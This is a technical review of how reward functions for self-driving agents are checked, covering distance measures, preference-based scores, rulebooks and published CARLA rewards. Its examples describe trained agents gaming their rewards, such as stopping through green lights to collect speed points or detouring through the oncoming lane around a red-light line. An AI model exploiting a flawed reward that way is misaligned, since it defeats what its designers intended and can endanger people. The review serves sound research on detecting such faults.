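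C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

Unlike EPIC, which picks S′ and S″ arbitrarily, this method uses a model of the environment to predict S′ from s and S″ from s′, so almost all the moves could happen. The last term can still combine states that don't quite follow each other, but they are close. The second step is the same as in EPIC.

The researchers, most of them at Toyota Research Institute, tested DARD on two simulated tasks. In the first, an agent crosses a space full of moving balls, which they compare to traffic. They wrote a reward that matches the true one on every possible move and returns random noise on impossible moves. Policies trained on it did at least as well as those trained on the true reward. Its distance from the true reward was 0 under DARD but 0.64 under EPIC.

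The second task was to reach a target with a robot arm. Policies trained on one learned reward had an average return of 82, and policies trained on another had 33. With data from random actions, EPIC put the worse reward slightly closer to the true reward, at a distance of 0.165, compared with 0.182 for the better one. DARD ordered them correctly, at 0.050 for the better reward and 0.064 for the worse, but the gap was too small to show how much worse the second reward's policies performed. In another test, with 128 randomly weighted rewards, smaller distances generally corresponded to higher returns.

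DARD compares each move with its neighbours, so small errors in a learned reward dominate the result when all of those moves earn nearly the same reward. In a maze task, one learned reward had a DARD distance of 0.195 and an EPIC distance of 0.015. With steps five times longer, neighbouring moves differed more, and a newly learned reward had a DARD distance of 0.016. This weakness could matter for driving, where steps are often as short as in the original maze task and neighbouring moves would also differ very little.

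Wulfe and colleagues also warn that a model learned from ordinary driving may never predict a collision, so DARD could score two rewards that differ only in their collision terms as equivalent. If the data contain some collisions, DARD should still detect a difference.

Skalse and colleagues remove another difference that can't affect any policy. Suppose that braking on a wet road has a 50% chance of stopping the car in time. One reward gives 2 for stopping in time and 0 for sliding on, and another gives 1 either way. The average reward for braking is 1 under both, so each policy has the same expected return under either reward, but EPIC can still assign them a nonzero distance.

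Their *STARC* measures, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, form a whole family. One member uses the canonical form

C(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)].

S′ is now the state that actually follows from s and a, averaged over the possible outcomes, and V(s) is the average return from s under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. The program divides each reward's result by its overall size to remove the scale, then measures the distance between the two. It has to estimate V from simulated runs, which uses some of the same tools as training, but it never improves the policy.

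A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. Otherwise, it bounds the loss under the trusted reward when someone replaces a policy with another that the designer's reward ranks at least as high. That loss is at most a constant times the distance, and for some pair of policies it is at least a smaller constant times the distance. Almost any two different rewards are hackable, but hacking can't do much damage if the distance is small.

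In tests on small random environments with 32 states and four actions, the researchers compared 49,152 pairs of rewards and correlated each measure with the actual regret. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC measure. STARC's advantage is clear, but these environments are very different from a road. On a continuous robot task, where a program can only estimate the distance from samples, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, although the two are equivalent and the distance should be 0. The distance from the true reward was 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the true reward with its sign reversed. The order is right, but a designer who saw only the 0.90 couldn't tell that the two rewards were equivalent.

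Even an exact STARC distance measures harm in a way that may not suit driving. Its bound expresses the loss as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible policies. In the example with the −1,000 penalty, a car that crashes once in every eleven attempts scores −90 under the trusted reward, while waiting scores 0. The gap between always crashing and always crossing safely is 1,001, so the loss is only 9% of the gap, though few people would consider crashing that often a small mistake.

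### A fault that distances ignore by design

All three distances treat potential-based shaping as harmless. This is correct for discounted drives that never end, but a real drive can end in a crash. The earlier hint of 1 point for every 100 metres of progress gives a car that crashes halfway along a 1,000-metre route 5 points more than a parked car. If the rest of the reward is just a 3-point penalty for crashing, adding the hint makes the crashed car score higher than the parked one instead of lower.

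If the program applies the hint's formula to every move, EPIC removes the hint and gives a distance of zero between the rewards with and without it. The distance is also zero for the corrected hint, whose potential is zero wherever a drive ends. So EPIC can't distinguish a harmless hint from one that makes crashing better than parking.

Points for distance along a route have exactly this form when there is no discounting, so EPIC and its successors might miss the most serious fault that Knox and colleagues found. To remedy this with little extra computation, a program can also add up the returns of some complete drives, including ones that end early, and check whether both rewards rank them in the same order.

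### Where would the trusted reward come from?

All of this assumes that a trusted reward exists. It usually does in research on reward learning, where the experimenters write the true reward, hide it from the learning program and measure how close the learned reward comes. Gleave and colleagues say this comparison is rarely possible outside benchmarks. A driving team with a reward it fully trusted would have little reason to write another, except perhaps to speed up learning.

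One proposal is to compare several rewards and look for clusters, because a large cluster is more likely to be correct if several methods arrived at it separately. That seems risky for handwritten driving rewards. Seven of the nine in the survey share the same fault, so the largest cluster could easily consist of bad rewards.

Wulfe and colleagues make two suggestions for driving or similar robotics. The first is to have experts label the rewards in a small set of demonstrations, fit a benchmark reward to the labels, and compare other learned rewards with it. The second is to compare a reward with its previous version whenever a team retrains it on new data. If the distance is large, the team can inspect the cases where the two versions differ. This is probably the most practical use of a distance in driving, but it only detects change. If the old reward penalized crashes too little, a new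 reward close to it probably will too.

### Scoring a reward against ranked drives

People who can't say what number a crash should get can usually still say which of two drives is better. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* uses such judgements to calculate the *trajectory alignment coefficient*. It takes pairs of drives that a person has compared, compares the same pairs by their returns, and measures the agreement:

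σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ counts pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y₀ counts pairs that tie only in the person's judgement. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. It is a version of Kendall's τ, which Booth and colleagues used to compare rankings of rewards.

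The paper illustrates it with four options: a successful drive, a parked car, a crash, and a gamble that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise crashes. The returns are 10 for success, 0 for parking and −50 for a crash, so the gamble has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, and the reward ranks it above parking. A person would probably rank success first, then parking, then the gamble, then the crash. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, which gives (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67.

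The table shows what happens to the coefficient as the designer makes the crash penalty larger.

| Return for a crash | Value of the gamble | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 4 | 0.67 |
| −90 | 0, tied with parking | 0.91 |
| −100 | −1 | 1 |

The last reward has a perfect score, but it still ranks driving above parking for a car that crashes on one trip in twelve. The coefficient covers only options that someone has ranked, so a test of risk has to include gambles with about the crash rate that people would accept.

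The coefficient also gives every pair equal weight. The reward of Liang and colleagues ranks a certain crash above staying at home, yet it scores 0.33 on the same four options, which is poor but still positive. If a reward gets ten pairs out of 1,000 wrong, the coefficient is 0.98, even if in all ten it ranks a crash above a parked car. It would be sensible to report crash pairs separately.

Unlike the distances, the coefficient needs no trusted reward and no model of the road. It detects a progress hint that ranks a crash above a parked car, as long as the data include such a pair and the program calculates the return the agent would actually receive. Rescaling the reward doesn't change the coefficient. In endless drives, neither does potential-based shaping, provided that both members of each pair start from the same distribution of states. Recorded drives start in many different places,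 so testers who use them should compare drives from similar starting situations.

### Does the coefficient help designers?

The paper tested the coefficient on 11 people who work with reinforcement learning, using the small world of food and water in which Booth and colleagues' participants had struggled. Each person saw a ranking of 12 trajectories and then repeatedly chose the better of two rewards. They chose the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the formulas, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they also saw both the coefficient and a plot of the rankings. With the coefficient, they rated the workload at about 2 out of 7, down from 3.2 without it.

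The ranking in this experiment came from the task's own measure of success, used in place of an expert, so the participants received a number calculated from the same measure the researchers later used to judge them. The result is good evidence that the coefficient can identify the better reward when the ranking is right, but it doesn't show how well it works when real people provide the ranking.

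A second study, in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, is more realistic. One of the researchers watched 148 pairs of video clips of a simulated moon lander and chose the better landing in each. Eleven other practitioners then tuned the eight weights of a reward to match those preferences. All eleven could see the returns of both clips in each pair they were shown, but only six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on the rewards from those six landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for agents trained on the rewards from the other five.

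The difference is barely statistically significant, and the groups are tiny. The average and standard error for the group without the coefficient match those of one complete success and four complete failures. People with the coefficient changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others, so it didn't save much work. The researchers then trained reward models to maximise a smooth version of the coefficient directly. They report that these models captured different driving styles in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 better than models trained with the standard method.

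### How few questions are enough?

Ranking drives takes time, so it would help to know which comparisons are worth making. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) looked for the smallest set of questions that can establish whether an agent shares a person's values, which they compared to a driving test. They proved that, under certain conditions, a test of fixed length can cover infinitely many environments. They also tried approximate versions of the test in grid worlds and a simulated driving task.

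A short test can work for a simple reward. Suppose the reward has only two terms, for arriving and for crashing, and parking scores 0. If it ranks parking above a car that crashes once in 1,000 trips, it must also rank parking above every car that crashes more often. One comparison at the right crash rate then replaces thousands of others. A real driving reward has many more terms, and each adds new trade-offs. Testing an agent exactly is even harder. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) notes that this requires sampling the policy in every possible state, and driving has far too many states for that.

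The program can calculate as many returns as needed from a reward function with very little compute, so the main limit is the person's time. The test gives a pass or a fail, so it works better as a final check than as a guide for gradual tuning.

### Screening rewards that a language model has written

A quick score is especially useful when a language model writes the rewards, because it can produce candidates much faster than anyone can train agents on them. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes CARD, a system in which one component writes the reward code and another evaluates it using preferences between trajectories, so the system doesn't have to train an agent at every iteration. CARD matched or beat the methods it was compared with on most tasks, but this result measures the whole system, not the accuracy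 of the preference-based evaluation.

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tests whether the screening works on a driving task, although a racing game has no pedestrians and few of the rules of a public road. The system filters generated rewards before training by their trajectory alignment coefficient. This assumes that a reward that agrees with past preferences will also produce agents that perform well according to those preferences, which the researchers note is unproven. They checked how well the coefficient predicted preferences after training, using data sets of different sizes drawn from 400 preferences, and found it reliable only when the data set was above a certain size.

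Their main experiments had collected ten preferences per iteration, for at most four iterations, so they concluded that the filter had probably contributed little. In the food-and-water world, by contrast, coefficients from 12 trajectories closely matched those from 1,200. A grid of 16 squares allows far fewer behaviors than a racetrack, and a public road allows more than either.

The table lists what each method needs and how close its tests have come to driving.

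| Method | What it needs | Use in driving |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | A trusted reward and a broad set of moves | No driving test in the original paper |
| DARD | The same, plus a model of how the environment changes | Proposed for driving, tested on moving balls and a robot arm |
| STARC | A trusted reward and a simulator or model | No driving test in the original paper |
| Trajectory alignment coefficient | Ranked drives | A four-option example and a racing game |
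| Value alignment verification | A person's answers or explicit reward, and a well-chosen set of questions | A simulated driving task |
| Screening of generated rewards | Preferences between trajectories | A racing game |

None of these tests used a handwritten reward for public roads with a known fault. The nine rewards from the survey would suit such a test, just as they would suit a test with a model checker, and it would take little work. People could rank a few hundred short drives, including crashes, near misses and long waits, and a program could then calculate the coefficient for all nine rewards within minutes. Most of the work would be finding the drives and getting people to agree on the ranking.

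## Where could an automatic test get its driving situations and its verdicts?

Like any software test, an automatic test of a reward function needs inputs and a test oracle. The inputs are pairs of drives through the same situation, and the oracle determines which drive in each pair is better. Researchers have built several possible oracles and programs that generate driving situations, but mostly to test cars. Nobody seems to have combined them to search for faults in a reward function.

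### Situations from scenario generators

In their review, Abouelazm and colleagues suggest starting from *critical-scenario generation*, in which a program creates or alters traffic situations until the car under test is in danger. They call this a first step and don't explain how to get from a dangerous situation to a verdict on a reward.

*ScenePilot* (2026) sorts the generators into three families. Data-driven generators replay or alter recorded traffic, which is realistic but contains few dangerous moments. Knowledge-based generators build scenes from traffic rules and expert templates, so they cover only what the experts thought of. Adversarial generators steer other road users towards a collision. They find failures faster, but often without checking that real vehicles could move that way.

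One adversarial method, adaptive stress testing, has its own reward function, which a search program tries to maximise by making the tested car fail. The program can easily find the same crash repeatedly, so *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) adds a reward for failures that differ from the best ones found so far. To compare two paths, the program cuts each into the same number of segments and compares the segments' centres. In *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a language model adds one dangerous road user to a harmless scene, guided by a store of driving knowledge that keeps the result plausible.

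*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) is the closest system to a reward test. It describes each scene as a short program with ranges instead of fixed values, such as a speed of 7 to 10 for another car. A search program picks values from the ranges, simulates the drive, scores it against a list of prioritised rules and uses the score to choose the next values. The benchmark has 200 common scenes and 27 near-accidents based on collision reports from California. With the two driving agents tested, 77% to 99% of the simulated drives broke at least one rule.

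### From failing cars to wrongly ranked drives

All these generators search for situations in which a car drives badly, whereas a reward test needs two drives that the reward ranks in the wrong order. A scene in which every possible drive ends in a crash is a success for an adversarial generator but nearly useless for a reward test, because it contains no better drive to compare. Conversely, the car waiting at the blocked road is in no danger, but that scene can expose a reward that ranks crashing above waiting. A generator that searches only for near-collisions would probably never produce it.

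The search could work as follows:

1. Choose settings for a scene, such as the speed of a cyclist and the length of the road.
2. Produce several drives through the scene, including careful ones, dangerous ones and one in which the car waits.
3. Calculate the return G of each drive.
4. Ask the oracle which drive in each pair is better, and skip the pair if it gives no verdict.
5. If the oracle favours drive τ₁ but G(τ₂) is at least as high as G(τ₁), save the pair and its margin, G(τ₂) − G(τ₁).
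6. Change the settings to make the largest margin larger, and repeat. Prefer pairs that differ from those already saved.

This turns the preference-ordering check of Knox and colleagues into a search, so nobody has to think beforehand of a pair of drives that reveals a fault. It needs no trained agent, because the drives in step 2 can come from any source. *An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) does something close to steps 2 to 5. It samples random trajectories and compares each with what an expert driver did from the same starting state, but it uses the comparisons to tune a reward rather than to look for faults in a finished one.

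### Rulebooks

The verdicts could come from a *rulebook*, a finite set of rules with a priority order that can leave some rules unranked against each other. Each rule is a function that gives 0 to a drive that complies and a larger number the worse the violation. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed rulebooks for nuTonomy's self-driving cars and describe them in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019).

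Drive x is at least as good as drive y if every rule that x violates more than y is outweighed by a more important rule that x violates less. In symbols, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there must be a higher-priority rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y). If neither drive is at least as good as the other, the rulebook does not rank the two drives. In one of the paper's examples, a car can either hit an obstacle or swerve across a double solid line. The rule against collisions has priority, so the swerve is better.

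### Passing a cyclist

Suppose a car is behind a cyclist on a road with a solid centre line. The speed limit is 10 metres per second and the cyclist rides at 5. The car can follow the cyclist, cross the line to pass with plenty of room, or squeeze past inside the lane.

An invented but fairly ordinary reward gives up to 1 point per second for progress, in proportion to speed. It subtracts 1 point for each second the car spends over the line, 3 for each second within 1.5 metres of the cyclist, and 1 for swerving out and back. The table covers 20 seconds and leaves out the time the car needs to speed up.

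| Drive | Progress | Solid line | Clearance | Comfort | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the cyclist | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Crosses the line and passes wide | 20 | −6 | 0 | −1 | 13 |
| Squeezes past in the lane | 20 | 0 | −6 | 0 | 14 |

A rulebook could instead put clearance at the top, the solid line and progress below it, and comfort at the bottom, without ranking the solid line against progress. Squeezing past is the only drive that violates the clearance rule, so following and passing wide are both better. The rulebook gives no verdict between those two, because they tie on clearance, and following is worse on progress while passing wide is worse on the solid line.

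The reward ranks squeezing past the cyclist first, so the search saves two wrongly ranked pairs, with margins of 4 and 1. Finding them did not require deciding whether a driver should cross a solid line to pass a cyclist. People disagree about that, and the answer may depend on local law.

A team that wants a verdict on that pair too can add a priority. If the solid line outranks progress, following is better than passing wide, so the reward ranks a third pair wrongly. With the opposite priority, the reward ranks that pair correctly. Censi and colleagues prove that neither adding a priority nor adding a new rule below all the others overturns a verdict the rulebook already gives. A tester could therefore keep a small base rulebook that most people accept, extend it for each country, and still use every pair the base rulebook has decided.

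Step 6 matters as much as the verdicts. If the drive lasts T seconds, squeezing past returns T − 6 and following returns T/2, so the reward ranks this pair correctly when T is below 12 and incorrectly when T is above 12. At 60 seconds, squeezing past returns 24 more than following. A designer who sees only the 20-second scene might double the clearance penalty to 6 per second, which lowers the return for squeezing past to 8 and corrects both pairs. But at 60 seconds, squeezing past would still return more than following, 48 against 30, so the ranking would still be wrong.

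### When strict priority is too strict

As on the blocked road, the total penalty for waiting eventually exceeds any fixed penalty. So a long enough search will find conflicts between almost any weighted sum and a strict rulebook. Only some of these conflicts are real faults. Few people would object if the car followed the cyclist for ten minutes and then passed at 1.49 metres for an instant.

Chang and colleagues do turn a rulebook into a weighted sum by giving each rule a weight of 2ᵐ, where m is the number of less important rules. In their example with four rules, the weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1, so breaking the top rule counts for more than breaking all the others together. This works because each rule counts at most once per drive. But driving rewards usually penalize violations at each step, so the penalties for small violations can add up without limit.

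People don't follow strict priorities either. *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) compared a rulebook with people's choices between pairs of simulated drives. In one pair, a car either passed far too close to a vehicle on its right or strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook ranks driving on the wrong side as the more serious violation, but all 14 people who judged the pair preferred the car that strayed. The researchers suggest ignoring violations of a higher-ranked rule when they fall below a threshold learned from data. A reward test could do the same, but it would miss some small, real faults.

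### Rules that a program can check

A program can apply a rule only if someone has defined it exactly. *Signal temporal logic* is a common language for this, with operators such as G for "at every moment" and F for "at some moment". The speed limit becomes G(speed < limit), and reaching the destination becomes F(car inside target area). The logic also measures how badly a rule is broken, which a rulebook needs. Chang and colleagues wrote 14 of their 19 driving objectives this way. The other five, including lane centring and comfort, are quantities to keep small.

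The standard measure of the degree of violation sometimes needs correcting. For a car leaving the road, the obvious measure is how much of the car is off the road, but this stops growing once the whole car is off. A car one metre from the kerb then scores the same as one fifty metres away, so the team added a term for distance.

Small choices in the definitions also change verdicts. Testing only whether the car's centre, rather than its whole outline, was on the correct side of the road changed 69 verdicts and lowered agreement with human preferences by two percentage points. Temporal logic makes such choices visible, but it doesn't determine which of two broken rules matters more, so the formalised rules still need a priority order.

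### How often do people agree with the rules?

Helou and colleagues made 576 drives through 92 scenes, and 65 people with North American driving experience compared 1,682 pairs of these drives. Several people judged each pair, for a total of 40,560 judgements. Experts had written the rulebook without seeing these data. It gave no verdict on 118 pairs and agreed with the crowd's ranking on 78.9% of the rest, slightly less often than the median annotator, who agreed 84.1% of the time.

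The crowd's verdicts can be wrong. In a pair where one car hit a pedestrian and the other hit a vehicle, five of 34 people chose the car that hit the pedestrian. They may not have seen the pedestrian being hit, since the researchers say their videos didn't always show collisions clearly. Two models trained on the preferences also chose that car, a choice the rulebook rules out. Viewers also find it hard to judge speed and comfort from a simulation.

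On the same data, Chang and colleagues' rulebook reached 80.9% agreement without any rules for progress or comfort. Tuning a separate priority order for each scene raised agreement to about 86%, but that figure seems to come from the same preferences used for the tuning, so it is probably too high. The tuning did sensibly change the order for situations where pedestrians walked up to the car. The original order favoured a sudden lane change to keep clear of them, while most people wanted the car to continue predictably.

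Much lower figures come from tests of EPDMS (Extended Predictive Driver Model Score), a widely used benchmark score for planned drives of a few seconds. *Drive-JEPA* (2026) gives the formula:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × [5(EP + TTC) + 2(LK + HC + EC)] / 16.

The first four factors cover collisions, staying on the road, driving direction and traffic lights. The score multiplies them, so a complete failure on any of them makes it zero. The rest is a weighted average of progress (EP), time to collision (TTC), lane keeping (LK) and two measures of comfort (HC and EC). Each part lies between 0 and 1.

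Suppose one car leaves its lane to get around a stopped van. It scores 0 for lane keeping and 1 for everything else, for a total of 14/16, or 0.875. Another car stays in the lane but makes only 80% of the possible progress, for a total of 15/16, or about 0.94. A 0 for lane keeping lowers the total as much as losing 40% of the possible progress, whatever the reason for leaving the lane.

*DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected pairs like this, each made up of a human driver's trajectory and an alternative from a large stock of trajectories. On the 1,166 pairs in the test set, EPDMS agreed with the human label only 41.4% of the time, which is worse than chance. However, the researchers had looked for scenes where they expected the score to fail, and one of them labelled the whole test set alone. The result shows that the score can go badly wrong when context matters, but it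 doesn't show that the score is wrong on most drives.

*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) removed 304 pairs as ambiguous, and EPDMS agreed 56.5% of the time on the remaining 862. The choice of pairs may explain most of the difference. In exactly 304 pairs, the annotator had preferred a slower human drive to a faster alternative with an otherwise perfect score. EPDMS gets all of those wrong, because more progress always scores higher. If those were the pairs removed, the smaller set no longer tests whether a score rewards sensible caution.

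| Source of verdicts | Pairs | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Rulebook (Helou and colleagues) | 1,564 with a verdict | 78.9% |
| EPDMS (Song and colleagues) | 1,166 hard pairs | 41.4% |
| EPDMS (Sun and colleagues) | 862 hard pairs | 56.5% |
| Fixed rules, with a model choosing which apply (Sun and colleagues) | 862 hard pairs | 82.8% |

A simpler way to make fixed rules less strict is to filter out violations that the human driver in the same recorded scene also committed. EPDMS can include such a filter, as *PriorEye* (2026) describes. With it, the car that went around the van would score 1 if the human had also left the lane. But a generated scene has no human recording, so a search for new situations can't use the filter.

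### Vision-language models as judges

The last row of the table uses a *vision-language model*, which takes images as well as text. The model selects which of seven rules apply to the scene, and ordinary code then calculates how well the drive complies with them. For example, the model can switch off the lane-keeping rule beside a construction zone. Sun and colleagues also had people label 33,577 two-second clips of human driving as reasonable or not. On a test set of 1,083 clips, a reasonable clip scored higher than an unreasonable one about 79% of the time with their method and 58% with EPDMS. These clips, too, came from drives on which the rule-based scores were low.

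The model can switch off any rule, including the one against collisions. A reward test would be safer with the collision rule always on, because otherwise the oracle might accept the drives the test is meant to catch.

Song and colleagues trained a model to compare two trajectories directly, and its choice matched the human label on 76% of pairs. When they swapped the order of the two trajectories, the model chose the same one only 82% of the time. A tester could run each pair in both orders and discard pairs with conflicting answers, which would double the computation but remove some of the least reliable verdicts.

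An oracle with an accuracy of around 80% would produce mostly false alarms when testing a decent reward. Suppose a reward ranks 980 of 1,000 pairs correctly, and the oracle is right 80% of the time whether or not the reward is. The test flags 16 of the 20 real faults along with 196 correct pairs, so only about one flag in 13 is real. Someone would have to check every flag, so the test would no longer be automatic. If the oracle were wrong only once in 1,000 pairs, the test would flag about 20 real faults and one correct pair.

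Accuracy like that is realistic only for easy pairs, such as a crash and a safe drive, but those are still worth testing. A rulebook whose only rule forbids collisions would have caught all seven published rewards that rank a crash above a parked car.

### What exists already

Scenario generators, formalised rules, rulebooks and collections of human preferences already exist, and several are available to download. Chang and colleagues have connected a generator, a simulator and a rulebook in a working loop, but it runs only one driving agent through each scene and measures how badly that agent breaks the rules. To test a reward, the loop would have to produce several drives per scene, calculate their returns, and look for pairs of drives that the reward and the rulebook rank differently.

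That part is only a proposal. It seems to need little programming, since a team would reuse the scenes and rules and add the reward code. Producing drives that are both varied and physically possible would be harder, as would deciding how small a violation must be for the oracle to ignore it. Nobody has measured how many known reward faults such a search would find, or how many false alarms it would raise.

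### Why not train on the oracle?

A designer might ask why the agent shouldn't learn directly from an oracle that is good enough to judge a reward. One reason is that an oracle can leave some pairs of drives unranked. The rulebook for the cyclist scene doesn't rank following against passing wide, so the test skips that pair. A reward, however, has to score both drives and every step of each.

Ranking a few drives is also easier than scoring them. Song and colleagues chose pairwise judgements because no widely accepted scale exists for grading trade-offs such as leaving the lane to pass a stopped vehicle. Sun and colleagues point out that models trained only to pick the better of two drives give no explicit score, which limits their use as rewards. A test might need verdicts on only a few hundred pairs, while an agent may need a reward for millions of steps.

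The objection is stronger against an oracle that can score any drive by itself. Censi and colleagues already plan drives with their rulebook, and Sun and colleagues list training on their score as future work. But an agent trained on a score tends to find situations where the score is wrong, whereas a tester can use only pairs on which the score is reliable. A team that used its oracle as the reward would also need a second, independent oracle for testing, because a reward always passes a test against itself.

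## How are driving rewards written and checked in systems of 2025 and 2026?

Several recent papers include their driving rewards in full, but few describe testing the reward before training. One system for a racing game filters candidate rewards before training, and another team justifies its reward by design principles. Most teams still find faults in their rewards by watching a trained agent.

The rewards come from four sources: a single measure of progress, a mix of terms with random weights, a benchmark's own score, and code written by a language model. For four of the rewards, the published formulas give enough detail to compare the reward for crashing with the reward for staying parked, and all four allow far more risk than a passenger would accept.

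### Paying only for progress along the route

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, reward an agent in the CARLA simulator only for completing its route:

rₜ = RCₜ × p₁ × p₂ × … − T.

RCₜ is the percentage of the route that the car covers in step t, so a whole route is worth 100 points. Each factor p lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the reward while the car breaks a softer rule. For example, one factor is 0 while the car is in the oncoming lane, and another falls from 1 to 0 as the car's speed rises from the limit to 8 km/h above it. The drive ends if the car collides, runs a red light, misses a stop sign, leaves the road, takes a wrong turn or stands still for 90 seconds. The final penalty T is 1 for a collision or running a red light and 0 for the other events that end the drive.

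The team designed this reward after finding faults in the one used by Roach, a popular CARLA planner. Roach's reward adds up points for matching a desired speed, position and direction. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car earns full points for speed. CARLA's lights are red for long periods and only briefly green, and some agents learned to stay stopped through the green and wait for the next red. Many later stopped doing this but still slowed down as they approached a green light.

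A short calculation would probably have exposed the problem. Suppose the speed term gives 1 point per second and a light is red for 50 seconds and green for 10. A car that never moves earns at least 50 of the 60 points in each cycle and can't crash, so an agent that still drives badly earns more by staying still.

Jaeger and colleagues also found that the fault depended on the number of samples per update. With 256 samples, agents trained on Roach's reward reached a driving score of 34 out of 100, against 21 for agents trained on the new reward. With 1,024 samples, agents trained on Roach's reward wouldn't drive on many routes and scored 2, while those trained on the new reward scored 38. Much longer training with the new reward raised the score to 64.

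The paper justifies the new reward with three principles. The total reward is finite, the reward specifies what to achieve but not how, and the best policy under the reward is also the best under the benchmark's score. Anyone can check these from the formula, and the first rules out endless loops. The third covers only the best policy, because two rewards can have the same best policy and still rank all the others differently, including an agent that scores 64.

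### The parked car again

Under this reward, a full drive without violations returns 100. A car that crashes halfway returns 50 − 1 = 49. A parked car receives no reward while it waits, and its drive ends after 90 seconds with T = 0, so its total is 0. The crash therefore scores higher than parking, as it did under seven of the nine older rewards.

Discounting doesn't help, because the car earns all its progress points before it receives the penalty. A car that crashes any time after the first 1% of the route (ten metres on a one-kilometre route) scores higher than one that stays parked. The penalty T would have to exceed 50 for a crash halfway to score lower than staying parked. Jaeger and colleagues keep T small on purpose, so that an untrained agent doesn't lose points by setting off. The benchmark also favours crashing partway over staying parked, because it multiplies the share of the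 route completed by a penalty factor and gives a parked car zero.

The reward works better on the blocked road. Waiting carries no penalty and hitting the obstacle carries a penalty of 1, so without discounting the car gains nothing by hitting the obstacle instead of waiting.

Jaeger and colleagues leave out any term for time and rely on the discount factor, 0.99 per step, to make the agent hurry. That turns out to matter a great deal. Suppose a step lasts a tenth of a second and the route is one kilometre long. At the trained agent's average speed of 16.4 km/h, the discounted value of the drive ahead is about 4.6 points, and a ten-second wait reduces it to 1.7. If the car goes at once and crashes with probability c, it can expect

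4.6 × (1 − c) − c,

which is more than 1.7 whenever c is below about 52%. If going at once also triggers the near-collision factor, which halves the reward for the next 500 steps, the threshold falls to about 19%. Without discounting, no risk would be worth taking to save ten seconds. This is a property of the reward and the discount factor, and the trained agent may well be more careful than that, but it is the sort of number a designer would want to see before training.

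The team found another fault when it moved the method to nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic. Scenes there always last 15 seconds, so an agent that finished its route early had little reward left to lose. Agents drove aggressively and took less care to avoid collisions until the team added a small bonus for every moment without a serious violation. If the penalty T stays at 1, a car that finishes in ten seconds and then crashes gets a return of 99, while a careful one that covers 95% of the route gets 95. A test set that included a crash after arrival would have caught this, but that case is easy to forget.

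### Giving every driver different weights

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, an Apple system that trains a neural network to drive using random reward weights instead of weights chosen before training. Gigaflow fills simulated towns with up to 150 road users, all controlled by the same network. Each road user gains points for reaching its goals, avoiding collisions and keeping to its lane, and loses points for running red lights or stop signs and for harsh movements. The network receives the weights on these terms as an input, so it learns to drive cautiously or recklessly depending on their values.

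After 1.6 billion simulated kilometres of training, the researchers set the weights to favour safety and measured more than 3 million km of simulated driving between incidents. The method removes the worst part of weight tuning, retraining the agent after every change, but somebody still has to choose the weights for the finished car. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) notes that the design effort moves to searching the range of weights.

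Random weights also don't help if a term measures the wrong thing. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, used a similar reward on a map of Tartu, Estonia. An agent loses up to 1 point for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line on the map covers only the lane entering the junction. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected in CARLA, the car had gone around the line through the oncoming lane.

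The published weights show why this can increase the reward. If the reward compares the car's direction with its lane's direction, driving the wrong way loses at most 0.25 points per second, so a detour of under four seconds loses fewer points than crossing the line. The detour can also score better than waiting, because each waypoint is worth 0.25 points and they are about five seconds apart, so waiting ten seconds at the light delays 0.5 points of reward.

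Someone reading the formula would probably miss this because a penalty for crossing a red line looks right. A model checker could find it if the model included both lanes and the designer checked whether a car can enter the junction on red without the penalty. Comparing returns would also reveal it, but only if somebody had already thought of the detour. The researchers now suggest an extra penalty for driving through the junction itself on red.

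The other 84% of the violations came from a mismatch between CARLA's rule and the training reward. CARLA counts a violation if the light turns red before the car has fully entered the junction, even if the car has already crossed the line, while the training reward penalizes only crossing the line on red. Scoring one such drive under both rules would have revealed the difference.

Gigaflow's agents ran very few red lights, although Sisask and colleagues believe that its reward treats red lights in much the same way. If they are right, both rewards may contain the loophole, with only one set of agents exploiting it, so good behaviour by Gigaflow's agents would not show that its reward is free of the loophole.

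The Tartu reward deliberately omits a term for stop signs because the map doesn't distinguish them from yield signs, and the team doesn't want the car to stop at every yield sign. In 63 test scenes where two cars would have met at a junction or roundabout, the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time. The researchers would like to reward yielding but haven't found a general way to tell whether a car has yielded, and a checklist that flagged the missing term wouldn't solve that problem.

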